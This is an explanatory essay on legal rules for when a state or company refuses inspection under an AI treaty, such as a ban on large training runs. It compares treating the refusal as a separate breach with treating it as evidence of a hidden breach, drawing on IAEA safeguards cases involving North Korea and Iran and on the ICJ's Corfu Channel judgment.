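# Refusing Inspection Under AI Prohibitions: A Breach in Itself or Evidence of a Hidden Breach

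## What is the difference between punishing a refusal and inferring guilt from it?

An AI prohibition is a rule in a law or treaty that bans some way of building or using artificial intelligence outright. The banned activity, which people who work on AI policy often call a red line, might be a use, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, or the training of any model above a certain size. Outsiders can rarely see whether a company or state has broken the prohibition, because the work happens on chips inside guarded buildings. A prohibition therefore tends to need a second rule, an access duty, which requires the company or state to admit inspectors, answer questions, or hand over records, models or data.

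Some companies and states will break their duty to give inspectors access. They may refuse by locking the gate, delaying for months, or giving a tour that skips the one hall that matters. Whoever judges the refusal can treat it in two ways. On the separate-breach route, the refusal is itself a violation, whatever the inspectors would have found. On the evidentiary route, the refusal is only evidence that the forbidden activity itself (the underlying breach) took place.

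### A data centre and a locked gate

Suppose a treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this threshold in its draft treaty. Satellites show that power use at a data centre in one member state has jumped. The treaty's inspectorate asks to visit, and the state refuses.

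A large site can reach the threshold of 10^24 operations within days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the size above which satellites reliably find data centres. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 40 percent of its rated speed, the site performs 4 × 10^18 a second and reaches the threshold in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

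The satellite evidence is weaker than it sounds. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, ordinary satellite photographs are good for tracking construction but poor for tracking activity at a finished site. Heat-sensing satellites come closer to detecting the jump in the hypothetical. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* described a thermal image sharp enough to show which chillers and transformers were running at a Texas data centre, but that data centre was mining Bitcoin. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady 10-megawatt load could equally come from a smelter, a paper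 mill or a large hospital campus. Even if the site is full of AI chips, it may only be running existing models for customers (inference), which the treaty allows.

Inspectors on site could do much better. Training alternates between heavy computation and communication among the chips about once a second, and this rhythm shows in a site's power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for it. On simulated data, with an operator who was not trying to hide, the detector caught at least 96 percent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Other loads with a similar rhythm also set it off, and the rhythm alone does not give the total number of operations, so the inspectors would still want the site's logs. The host state has kept them from both the meter and the logs, so nobody outside knows what the chips were doing, though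 everyone knows that inspectors were refused entry.

### What the accuser has to prove

In the law of evidence, the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and it normally falls on whoever makes the allegation. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before accepting that a party has met its burden (Jus Mundi, *Standard of proof*, 2023).

Standards of proof vary. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022), an article on the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ranks proof beyond reasonable doubt highest. A common lower standard is the balance of probabilities, or preponderance of the evidence, which requires only that the fact be more likely than not. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a paper on International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of nuclear sites, calls this the usual standard in international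 fact-finding. But a secret training run in breach of a treaty is a grave charge, so judges may well want stronger proof.

If refusing inspection is a breach in itself, the inspectorate has an easy case. It must prove that the treaty entitled it to visit the site, that it made a proper request, and that the state did not let it in. The request and the refusal took place at the gate or in letters that both sides hold. The inspectorate could probably meet even the criminal standard of proof, and it does not have to prove anything about the chips.

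On the evidentiary route, the accuser must prove that a training run above 10^24 operations took place and that the host state is answerable for it. It might have thermal images, some records of chip purchases, and perhaps a whistleblower. The refusal adds to this evidence through an adverse inference, which is a decision-maker's conclusion that withheld evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. The reasoning is that a state with an innocent data centre and an easy way of proving it would normally do so. But states and companies also keep people out of buildings to protect military or commercial secrets. An adverse inference does not by itself move the burden of proof, so the accuser still loses if the evidence as a whole, including the refusal, falls short.

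### What the accused can answer, and how the matter ends

The defences also differ. If the charge is refusal, the state can argue that the request fell outside the treaty, or that it had a good temporary reason to keep people out. Carlson gives the example of a major safety problem at a nuclear site, which may justify closing it to inspectors for a limited time if the state makes a good-faith effort to satisfy them in some other way. The fact that the data centre was mining Bitcoin all along is no defence to a charge of refusal, though it is a complete defence if the charge is the training run.

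If the building really does hold military secrets, that is a decent defense against an inference of guilt, because secrecy explains the refusal about as well as guilt does. But it may not be a defense to the charge of refusing inspection, unless the treaty includes an exception for secrets.

A finding of refusal establishes that the state kept inspectors out, but leaves open whether anyone trained a banned model. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution on Iran, the agency's Board of Governors treated the two questions separately. It classed Iran's failures to cooperate as non-compliance, and stated in another paragraph that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. It did not find that any had. A finding that a state carried out a banned training run is a much more serious accusation, and it gives other states a better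 argument for acting against the chips or the model.

A refusal and the underlying breach also have different cures. A state cures a continuing refusal by letting inspectors in, although the days on which it kept them out remain a violation. It cures the underlying breach by ending the training run, and probably also by deleting or surrendering the model, since stopping the chips does nothing about a model that already exists. A state that admits inspectors after two weeks has ended its refusal, but a three-day training run could have finished long before they arrived. The inspectors would then have little to examine if the access duty covered only physical entry. Requiring the operator to preserve power records and chip logs as well would give late access some value.

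Punishing a refusal and inferring guilt from it also leave the accused with different lawful choices. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with lawsuits, raises the possibility that a party very worried about confidentiality could accept an adverse inference instead of granting access. Refusal is then lawful, and the inference does little harm to the refusing party if the other side has little other evidence. Where refusal is a separate breach, the host state can still keep inspectors out and accept the penalty, but doing so is a violation.

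### Four rules for the same refusal

Rules that treat a refusal as evidence vary widely in strength. The table sets out four rules in order of how far the refusal itself goes towards establishing that the banned training run took place.

| Rule | What the inspectorate must prove | What the state can answer | What the finding means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate breach | A valid request and a refusal | The request was invalid, or the treaty excused the refusal | The state kept inspectors out |
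| Permitted evidence | The training run, with the refusal as one item of evidence | No such run took place, or the refusal had another cause | The state broke the training ban |
| Rebuttable presumption | The refusal, plus any threshold evidence that the rule requires | Evidence that no such run took place | The state broke the training ban, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Deemed breach | A valid request and a refusal | The request was invalid, or the treaty excused the refusal | The law treats the state as having broken the training ban |

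Under the separate-breach rule alone, a refusal is not evidence on the question of training. Under the permitted-evidence rule, the decision-maker chooses how much weight to give the refusal and may give it none, which is a risk for an accuser that relies on this rule. When Brazil challenged Canadian support for aircraft exports at the World Trade Organization (WTO), Canada refused to give the panel information about debt financing from its export credit agency. The panel declined to draw an adverse inference, and the case summary in *Dispute Settlement* records that the WTO's Appellate Body found no legal error in that decision.

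A rebuttable presumption removes most of the risk. It treats a fact as established unless the other side rebuts it, but what rebuttal requires varies. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), which proposes a presumption against AI developers in copyright cases, distinguishes two versions. The weaker one, which the paper ties to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, shifts the burden of production, so the developer must produce evidence that its model has a clean history. The stronger one also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the developer must prove that history on the balance of probabilities. The paper's reason for shifting the burden is that training happens out of public view and only the developer holds the records.

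The difference between these versions matters a great deal in the data centre case. Suppose the host state still refuses entry but hands over plausible power logs. If only the burden of production has shifted, the logs may be enough to make the inspectorate prove the training run again, as it had to at the start. If the burden of persuasion has shifted as well, the state must convince the judges that the logs are true, and it loses if they find the evidence evenly balanced. The obvious way to rebut either version is to let the inspectors in, which is a point in favour of presumptions. This is a problem for a state with real military secrets, however, because it would have to reveal them to clear itself.

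The deemed-breach rule requires no more proof than the separate-breach rule, and it produces the gravest finding of the four. If a state turns inspectors away from a Bitcoin mine out of stubbornness, it is found to have trained a banned model, and it cannot clear itself by showing them the mining machines later. US trade officials have a similar practice, called "adverse facts available", in which they fill gaps in an uncooperative exporter's answers with unfavourable facts. Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO finds U.S. wrongly applies adverse facts available in win for Canada* reported that a WTO panel faulted the practice. US investigators had come across alleged subsidies that exporters had not disclosed, treated the omission as a failure to cooperate, and raised duties.

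One legal system can combine these rules. A treaty could make every refusal a separate breach and also let judges weigh the refusal when deciding whether the training run took place. It could add a presumption that applies only after, say, a second refusal, or only where other evidence already points to training. An inspectorate can also act before anyone reaches a finding. For ambiguous signs of a violation, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest increasingly burdensome steps, from a request for clarification through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to a temporary pause of the computing cluster or partial penalties. A pause is especially useful against a three-day training run, provided the inspectorate can confirm that the chips are off.

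### Two precedents that fit loosely

The natural model for treating refusal as a separate breach is nuclear inspection, particularly Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. However, that article sets out a procedure for reporting non-compliance to the Board and the UN Security Council, and the duty to let inspectors in depends on each state's own safeguards agreement, as Carlson explains. The natural model for treating refusal as evidence of a hidden breach is the ICJ's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), in which the court allowed freer inferences against a state with exclusive control of the territory where the evidence lay. That dispute was about naval mines in Albanian waters, though, and Albania had not turned away any inspectors. Anyone drafting an AI treaty can borrow from both models, but would still have to write into the treaty the duty to give access and the rule on what a refusal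 proves.

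## How does nuclear safeguards law make refusal a breach?

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections the IAEA uses to check that states are not turning civilian uranium or plutonium into weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept these inspections. Safeguards lawyers use "diversion" to mean moving nuclear material from peaceful use towards a weapon, which is this field's nearest equivalent to a banned training run.

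Diversion is very hard to prove from outside, but the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can act without proving it. The Board can find that a state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, or that the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion. It made both kinds of finding about Iran.

### From the access duty to the Security Council

Nearly all NPT members base their safeguards agreements on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. These agreements contain the access duty and cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Paragraph 3 obliges the state to cooperate, and paragraph 9 requires it to make sure that inspectors can do their work effectively. A state may object to a particular inspector, in which case the agency proposes someone else. If repeated rejections impede inspections,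 the Director General can take the matter to the agency's Board.

Under the template, a state may not keep inspectors out to protect commercial secrets, but the agency must keep what it learns confidential. If a state regards a facility's design as especially sensitive, inspectors can study the design documents on the state's premises and leave them there. An AI treaty could borrow this arrangement for model weights or training code.

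Routine inspections take place at agreed points in facilities that the state has declared. Because a forbidden activity may well be somewhere else, the template also provides for special inspections. Paragraph 73 allows the agency to make one to check a special report from the state, such as a report of lost material. The agency may also make one if it considers the information it has, including the state's explanations, insufficient for it to do its job. Paragraph 77 requires the state and the agency to consult at once, and gives inspectors access to additional places only if the state agrees.

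A state that turns down a special inspection has not obviously broken its agreement yet. It may dispute that the visit is necessary, and the template agreement lets it take the dispute to the Board and then to arbitration, which could last for months. But under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that an action by the state is essential and urgent to verify that nuclear material has not been diverted, it can call for that action without delay, whether or not arbitration has started. A state that still refuses can no longer use the unresolved dispute as a defence.

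Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the next steps. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it immediately, and must report the finding to all members of the agency and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, notes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the last steps can happen one after another or at the same time.

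If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials that the agency or its members supplied. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights. These measures will matter little to a state that gets little help from the agency. The report to the Security Council matters more, because the Council can impose sanctions.

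Breaking the duty to cooperate is enough for a finding under Article XII.C, because that article requires inspectors to check compliance with all the agreement's conditions as well as the promise not to use material for military purposes. The article sets no standard of proof. The Board decides by a simple majority of the states voting, and its members are diplomats who take instructions from their governments.

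### When the agency cannot verify

Paragraph 19 of the template goes further by letting the Board report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board needs no evidence of diversion and, strictly speaking, does not even need to conclude that the state did anything wrong. It could in principle make the same finding if an earthquake buried a uranium store.

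Paragraph 19 puts the practical burden on the inspected state. Gaps in the evidence are the reason for the report, whereas they would help a state accused of diversion. The state has to fill them by producing records or opening the building, and the Board must give it "every reasonable opportunity" to do so. The Board must also consider how much assurance earlier inspections provided, so one missed visit after years of full access should count for less than a long period without inspections.

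How soon a missed inspection leaves the IAEA unable to verify depends on the material. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, within one month. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the Director General's report of September 2025, mentions a letter of 30 July in which the agency told Iran that the check on its enriched uranium was already overdue. Inspectors had lost access to that uranium nearly seven weeks earlier.

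Paragraph 19 is softer than Article XII.C in one way, since the Board "may" report an inability to verify, while under Article XII.C it "shall" report non-compliance. But it is harsher in another, because paragraph 22 lets a state take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration but excludes disputes over a paragraph 19 finding.

Paragraph 19 allows a report to the Security Council on the ground that diversion has not been ruled out, without creating a rebuttable presumption that it occurred. If the treaty in the data centre example had a similar clause, the inspectorate would only have to say that it could not confirm that the chips had stayed below 10^24 operations, and the state could not complain that it had been accused of cheating.

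However, a clause of this kind needs a baseline. The IAEA can say that material is unverified because the state has declared how much it has and where, and inspectors have usually measured it before. Without an inventory of chips, an AI inspectorate could verify almost nothing about almost any treaty member, so the same finding would apply to most of them, including those that had never refused a visit.

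### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. The following month it declared its nuclear material, including about 90 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated this plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single batch in 1990.

Inspectors tested this account by taking samples at the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. Americium slowly builds up in separated plutonium as it decays, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same batch. North Korea had apparently separated undeclared plutonium, but the agency could not tell whether the amount was a few grams or several kilograms, which could have been enough for a bomb.

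Reprocessing waste shows how much fuel a plant has handled, so it would have helped to settle this. US satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, and North Korea seemed to have tried to disguise them. It said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused. On 25 February the Board decided that access was, in the words of paragraph 18, "essential and urgent", and gave North Korea about a month to comply.

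On 12 March, before the deadline, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' warning. A safeguards agreement remains in force as long as the state is a party to the treaty, so North Korea was still bound by its agreement during the notice period. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It reported both findings to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council passed resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its safeguards agreement, but imposed no sanctions.

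Before the refusal, plutonium samples had already cast serious doubt on North Korea's declaration. Even so, the Board did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium. This restraint was sensible. Iraq repeatedly obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, but it later emerged that it no longer had the weapons they suspected it of hiding.

The finding did not get inspectors into the waste sites. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. The 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production but put off the question of how much it had already made. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and when it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, inspectors had still not examined the two sites.

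### Iran, 2005 and 2025–26

The Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The 2005 finding rested largely on nuclear material and activities that Iran had failed to declare, while the finding of 12 June 2025 rests more directly on a failure to cooperate.

For years the IAEA had asked Iran to explain traces of man-made uranium at places Iran had never declared. The agency's Board found in its resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that Iran's many failures since 2019 to provide full and timely cooperation over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. In a separate paragraph, the Board found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It added that the Director General's inability to give assurance that Iran's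 programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

The resolution's preamble contains a more direct accusation, the Director General's conclusion that Iran did not declare nuclear material and nuclear-related activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that these were part of a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. Hiding nuclear material from the agency is itself a breach of a safeguards agreement, so the Board could have based its finding on this conclusion, but it relied mainly on Iran's failures to cooperate. The resolution does not give a reason, but it was probably that these failures were recent and the agency had a full record of them. The undeclared work was about two decades old, and the agency still did not know whether the material had been used up, mixed with other stocks or hidden.

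According to the resolution, Iran had "sanitized" locations and given explanations that were not technically credible. The problem was therefore not mainly denied access, and a duty only to grant access would have missed much of this behaviour. The same problem could easily arise if an AI company handed over every log inspectors asked for but edited the logs first.

The June 2025 resolution deferred the decision on the timing and content of the report to the Security Council. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the resolution, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency therefore lost access because of the war and its own withdrawal before Iran refused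 it.

In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran took no steps to carry it out. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution demanding full compliance.

The following February, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. Iran did not grant the agency's request to inspect the tunnels. The vehicles might have been there for repair work or to remove the uranium, and satellites could not show which.

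The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June, the Director General reported to the Board that the IAEA had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant during the reporting period. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the first attacks began, and the IAEA had been unable to check it for almost a year. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) reported that, by an IAEA yardstick, this is enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

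The Board has voted on four resolutions since the dispute came to a head.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance and inability to verify, and put off the report to the Security Council |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded full compliance and information on enriched uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance, and left the report open again |
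| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

In its June 2026 resolution, the Board dealt with the bombed sites somewhat indirectly. It recalled the earlier non-compliance finding about undeclared material and places, then regretted Iran's failure to remedy that non-compliance, "including" its failure to give access to declared uranium. The Board made no new non-compliance finding about the bombed sites alone, but it repeated the inability-to-verify finding, which fits them better.

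Three months later, in September, the Board acted on a resolution sponsored by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sponsors argued, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance, and that the Board had already put this off several times to give Iran a chance to change course. Iran had allowed no inspections since the June meeting.

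The Board had waited almost 15 months. Article XII.C says that the Board "shall" report but sets no deadline, which let it offer Iran time in exchange for cooperation. A deadline would have limited this bargaining. But the offer evidently did not persuade Iran, and there would be much less time to wait under a treaty on AI training.

### Iran's defences

Iran's government responded to the June 2025 finding by saying that none of the agency's reports had referred to non-compliance or diversion, Iran International reported. The resolution supports Iran's claim about diversion, because the Board found only that the agency could not rule it out. But this does not help Iran much, since neither of the Board's findings depended on proof of diversion.

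The claim about non-compliance is weaker. In May 2025 the Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at three places, which is a breach of a safeguards agreement whether or not the report used the word "non-compliance". Iran has a procedural argument, because under Article XII.C the process starts when inspectors report non-compliance. But the article does not require particular wording, and it leaves the finding to the Board. By June 2026, the Director General was calling the lack of access to Iran's enriched uranium a matter "of compliance" with its agreement, in a report to the Board.

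Iran made a stronger version of the argument before the September 2026 vote. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, said that Article XII.C requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency has never reported the diversion of even one gram. Article XII.C contains no such requirement, though it would be reasonable for a treaty to have one. Even if the article did require such evidence, the evidence would have to show a breach of the agreement, which need not be diversion. Unanswered letters and explanations that did not fit the samples are credible evidence of a failure to cooperate.

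Najafi's defence for the bombed sites is better. He argued that military attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", and relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allow a state to suspend a treaty obligation in some circumstances when performance becomes impossible or conditions change fundamentally. He also pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors because of the danger. No inspectorate can reasonably demand entry to a site under attack, and hostilities had flared up again in the week of the vote.

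Several facts suggest that this defence does not answer the whole charge. The non-compliance finding came a day before the first attack and concerned conduct since 2019, so the bombing cannot excuse that conduct. The June 2026 report lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect, and Iran had kept inspectors out of most of those too, although the later attacks may explain some of this. Iran also failed to send written reports on its uranium, which would not have required anyone to enter a damaged tunnel. The four Western governments replied in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away. That wording does not cover the risk of another air strike, which was Iran's main point.

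Impossibility is a stronger defence against a charge of refusal than against a finding that the agency cannot verify. If Iran cannot open its bombed sites, it has not wrongly refused access to them, but the agency still does not know where the uranium is. Paragraph 19 applies whether Iran refuses access or is unable to give it. This gives an inspectorate a useful fallback, but it is somewhat unfair to the state, which can end up before the Security Council partly because its enemies bombed the sites inspectors need to see.

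### How serious must a breach be?

Neither the IAEA Statute nor INFCIRC/153 defines non-compliance. Safeguards agreements are long and technical, and states sometimes file reports late or record a batch of material wrongly. If every such slip counted as non-compliance, the Board would have to report many states to the Security Council, because under the Statute it "shall" report any non-compliance it finds. In practice, the Board has applied some threshold of seriousness without defining it.

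The Board's findings of non-compliance look uneven. VCDNP (2022), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, counted six cases up to that year. They were Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Syria's case concerned a bombed building that the agency thought was very likely a reactor. South Korea is not on the list, although it admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. South Korea had cooperated once the enrichment became known, and the quantities were far too small for a weapon, but it was also a friend of several influential Board members.

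Goldschmidt regards the treatment of South Korea as a bad precedent. He wants clarity about what counts as non-compliance and how the agency should identify it, because a state has less reason to fear being found non-compliant if it expects a political argument over the finding. He has also proposed that the Security Council adopt generic resolutions in advance, setting out the consequences for any state the Board finds in non-compliance. These resolutions would not affect states in good standing and would, at least formally, treat friends and adversaries the same way.

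Carlson, who used to run Australia's safeguards office, is more willing to leave room for judgement. He accepts that small or inadvertent failures need not count as non-compliance, and lets the Board decide whether a particular failure is serious enough. This avoids pointless referrals, but it also gives a state's allies on the Board a defensible reason to vote against a finding of non-compliance.

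Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, has a more basic objection about the agency's mandate. He argues that a safeguards agreement empowers the agency to check that declared material stays in peaceful use, but gives it no general power to investigate whether the declaration is complete. If he is right, a state that declines to answer questions about undeclared places may not have refused anything it owed. Paragraph 2 of the template counts against his reading. It gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all material in all peaceful nuclear activities, which inspectors could hardly do if they could check only what the state chose to list. The Board has also acted on the broader reading since the North Korean case.

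The seriousness of a refusal is hard to measure because nobody knows what inspectors would have found, so the Board's members have looked at the refusal itself. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Biggs (2025) put Australia's case for the June 2025 finding, citing how long Iran had failed to answer, its clean-up of all four places under investigation, and its repeated removal of experienced inspectors. An accuser can document all of these without knowing what happened to the uranium. Drafters of an AI treaty could write down similar criteria, and it would probably help to do so before the first case, when nobody yet knows whose ally the accused will be.

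A serious refusal may also be a "material breach", which under treaty law lets the other parties suspend the treaty, but the Board does not decide whether non-compliance reaches that level.

### Access after the finding

The Security Council took up Iran's case on 27 October 2026. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran to grant access without further delay. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic, since Russia and China can veto sanctions. Both countries had voted against the September resolution in the IAEA Board. A majority of the Board can report a state to the Council without their consent, but it cannot make the Council act.

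Little changed over the following month. On 13 November, the agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran had declared the plant in June 2025, but inspectors were due to visit on the day that Israel attacked and have still not seen it. Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat, but promised to resume its obligations once conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). At the Board's meeting that month, Grossi said that the only inspections in the last quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

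It would be unfair to blame all of this on the Board's findings, because two rounds of bombing came between the first finding and the referral. Nobody can say whether Iran would have answered the agency's questions if Israel had not attacked. But Iran responded to the June 2025 finding by ordering a new enrichment site and better centrifuges, which suggests that the finding alone was unlikely to produce cooperation. North Korea is a clearer test because no one attacked it, and it did not open its waste sites either.

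Iran's earlier referral turned out somewhat better. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency. When Iran did not comply, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and wider inspections in return for the suspension of those sanctions. In January 2016 it began applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. It stopped in February 2021, after the United States left the deal.

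A non-compliance finding therefore contributed to better access once, in Iran, but the improvement took ten years and lasted five. The finding gave the UN Security Council a legal and political basis for acting without proof that Iran had built or tried to build a weapon, and the sanctions gave Iran something to gain by letting inspectors in. The improvement also depended on Russia and China voting for sanctions, which they did between 2006 and 2010 and are very unlikely to do now.

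## What did the International Court of Justice infer in Corfu Channel?

The IAEA's Board could report Iran to the Security Council without proving diversion, because under its rules an inability to verify is reason enough. A court deciding a dispute between states usually has no such rule, so the accuser has to prove the breach. Lawyers who want to prove a hidden breach by inference usually start from the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), which held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors. But the court inferred only that Albania knew about a minefield, and it inferred nothing from Britain's refusal to hand over documents in the same case.

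### Two explosions and three accusations

The Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the mainland. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers there. Albania said foreign ships needed its permission to cross its waters, while Britain claimed the right of innocent passage, which lets ships sail peacefully through an international strait. On 22 October Britain sent two cruisers and two destroyers through the channel, partly to see how Albania would react. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda. The other destroyer, *Volage*, struck a second mine while towing *Saumarez*. The explosions killed 44 men by Britain's count, or 45 according to the ICJ's summary of the case.

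Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines of the German GY type in the same part of the channel. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it twice in early 1945, so the minefield was new. Albania suggested that someone had laid it after 22 October, in which case it could not have caused the explosions. But the court's naval experts thought that only moored mines of a similar size could have done the damage. For Albania to be right, at least two such mines must have survived all the sweeps and lain close together just where someone later laid a minefield. The court found this too improbable to accept.

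Britain's most serious accusation was that Albania had laid the mines itself. Britain offered no evidence for this, and Albania replied that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats.

Britain put more effort into showing that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen men loading mines on to two minesweepers at Sibenik. He said the ships left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. Britain added that Yugoslavia was Albania's only neighbour with GY mines, and that the two countries had signed a treaty of friendship in July.

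The court sent two experts to Sibenik to check this account, and still found it insufficient. Even if Kovacic was telling the truth, he had only seen ships leave port, and nobody had seen them lay mines off Saranda. Britain had not proved that Yugoslavia owned any GY mines, and a treaty of friendship does not show that two governments committed a crime together. The court wrote that so grave a charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". It concluded that nobody knew who had laid the mines.

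Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it. This argument succeeded.

### What control of territory changes

The court first considered what it could infer from the mines' presence in Albanian waters. It held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that its government knew about an unlawful act there or who committed it, and does not shift the burden of proof. Other states may still ask the government for an explanation. The government cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and may have to say what it did to find out.

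Control of territory does affect how the accuser may prove its case. Only Albania could freely investigate on its own coast, so Britain was unlikely to have direct proof of what Albania knew. The court therefore allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". It said such evidence carries special weight when several linked facts lead to a single conclusion.

The court also said that the inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt", which is very close to the criminal standard. Britain could use more kinds of evidence than usual, but the evidence as a whole still had to make the court almost certain.

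In the data centre example, the host state would have to give some account of the jump in power use, and claiming ignorance would not be enough. But the inspectorate would still lose its case if an innocent explanation remained reasonable.

### How the court concluded that Albania knew

Albania had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946. Its battery had fired on the British cruisers under a standing order, and a week after the explosions its forces fired on a UN relief agency's tug and barges. Captain Ali Shtino, who had stood in for the coastal commander shortly before 22 October, testified that lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel to him. Since the minefield was recent, someone must have laid it during this period of close watch. The court thought this made Albania's claim of ignorance somewhat improbable, even before it considered other evidence.

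Albania's behaviour after the explosions made its claim not to have known about the minelaying less believable. In November it sent two telegrams to the UN Secretary-General protesting against the British minesweeping. Neither complained about the minefield, although laying mines in Albanian waters without permission would have seriously violated Albania's sovereignty. Albania did not warn shipping about the mines even after the British had found them, and it opened no investigation, whereas Greece appointed a commission at once. The court thought this behaviour would make sense if Albania had known about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

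The court also wanted to know whether lookouts on the coast would have seen the minelayers. Its experts, naval officers from countries neutral in the dispute, could not settle this from documents alone, so the court sent them to Saranda. On a moonless night in January 1949, they tested whether people at St George's Monastery, where Albania had a lookout post, could detect a blacked-out motor ship 27 metres long. Observers there could hear its engine at 1,800 metres and see it at up to about 1,900. The real minelayers would have spent at least two hours in the area and passed within about 500 metres of the shore.

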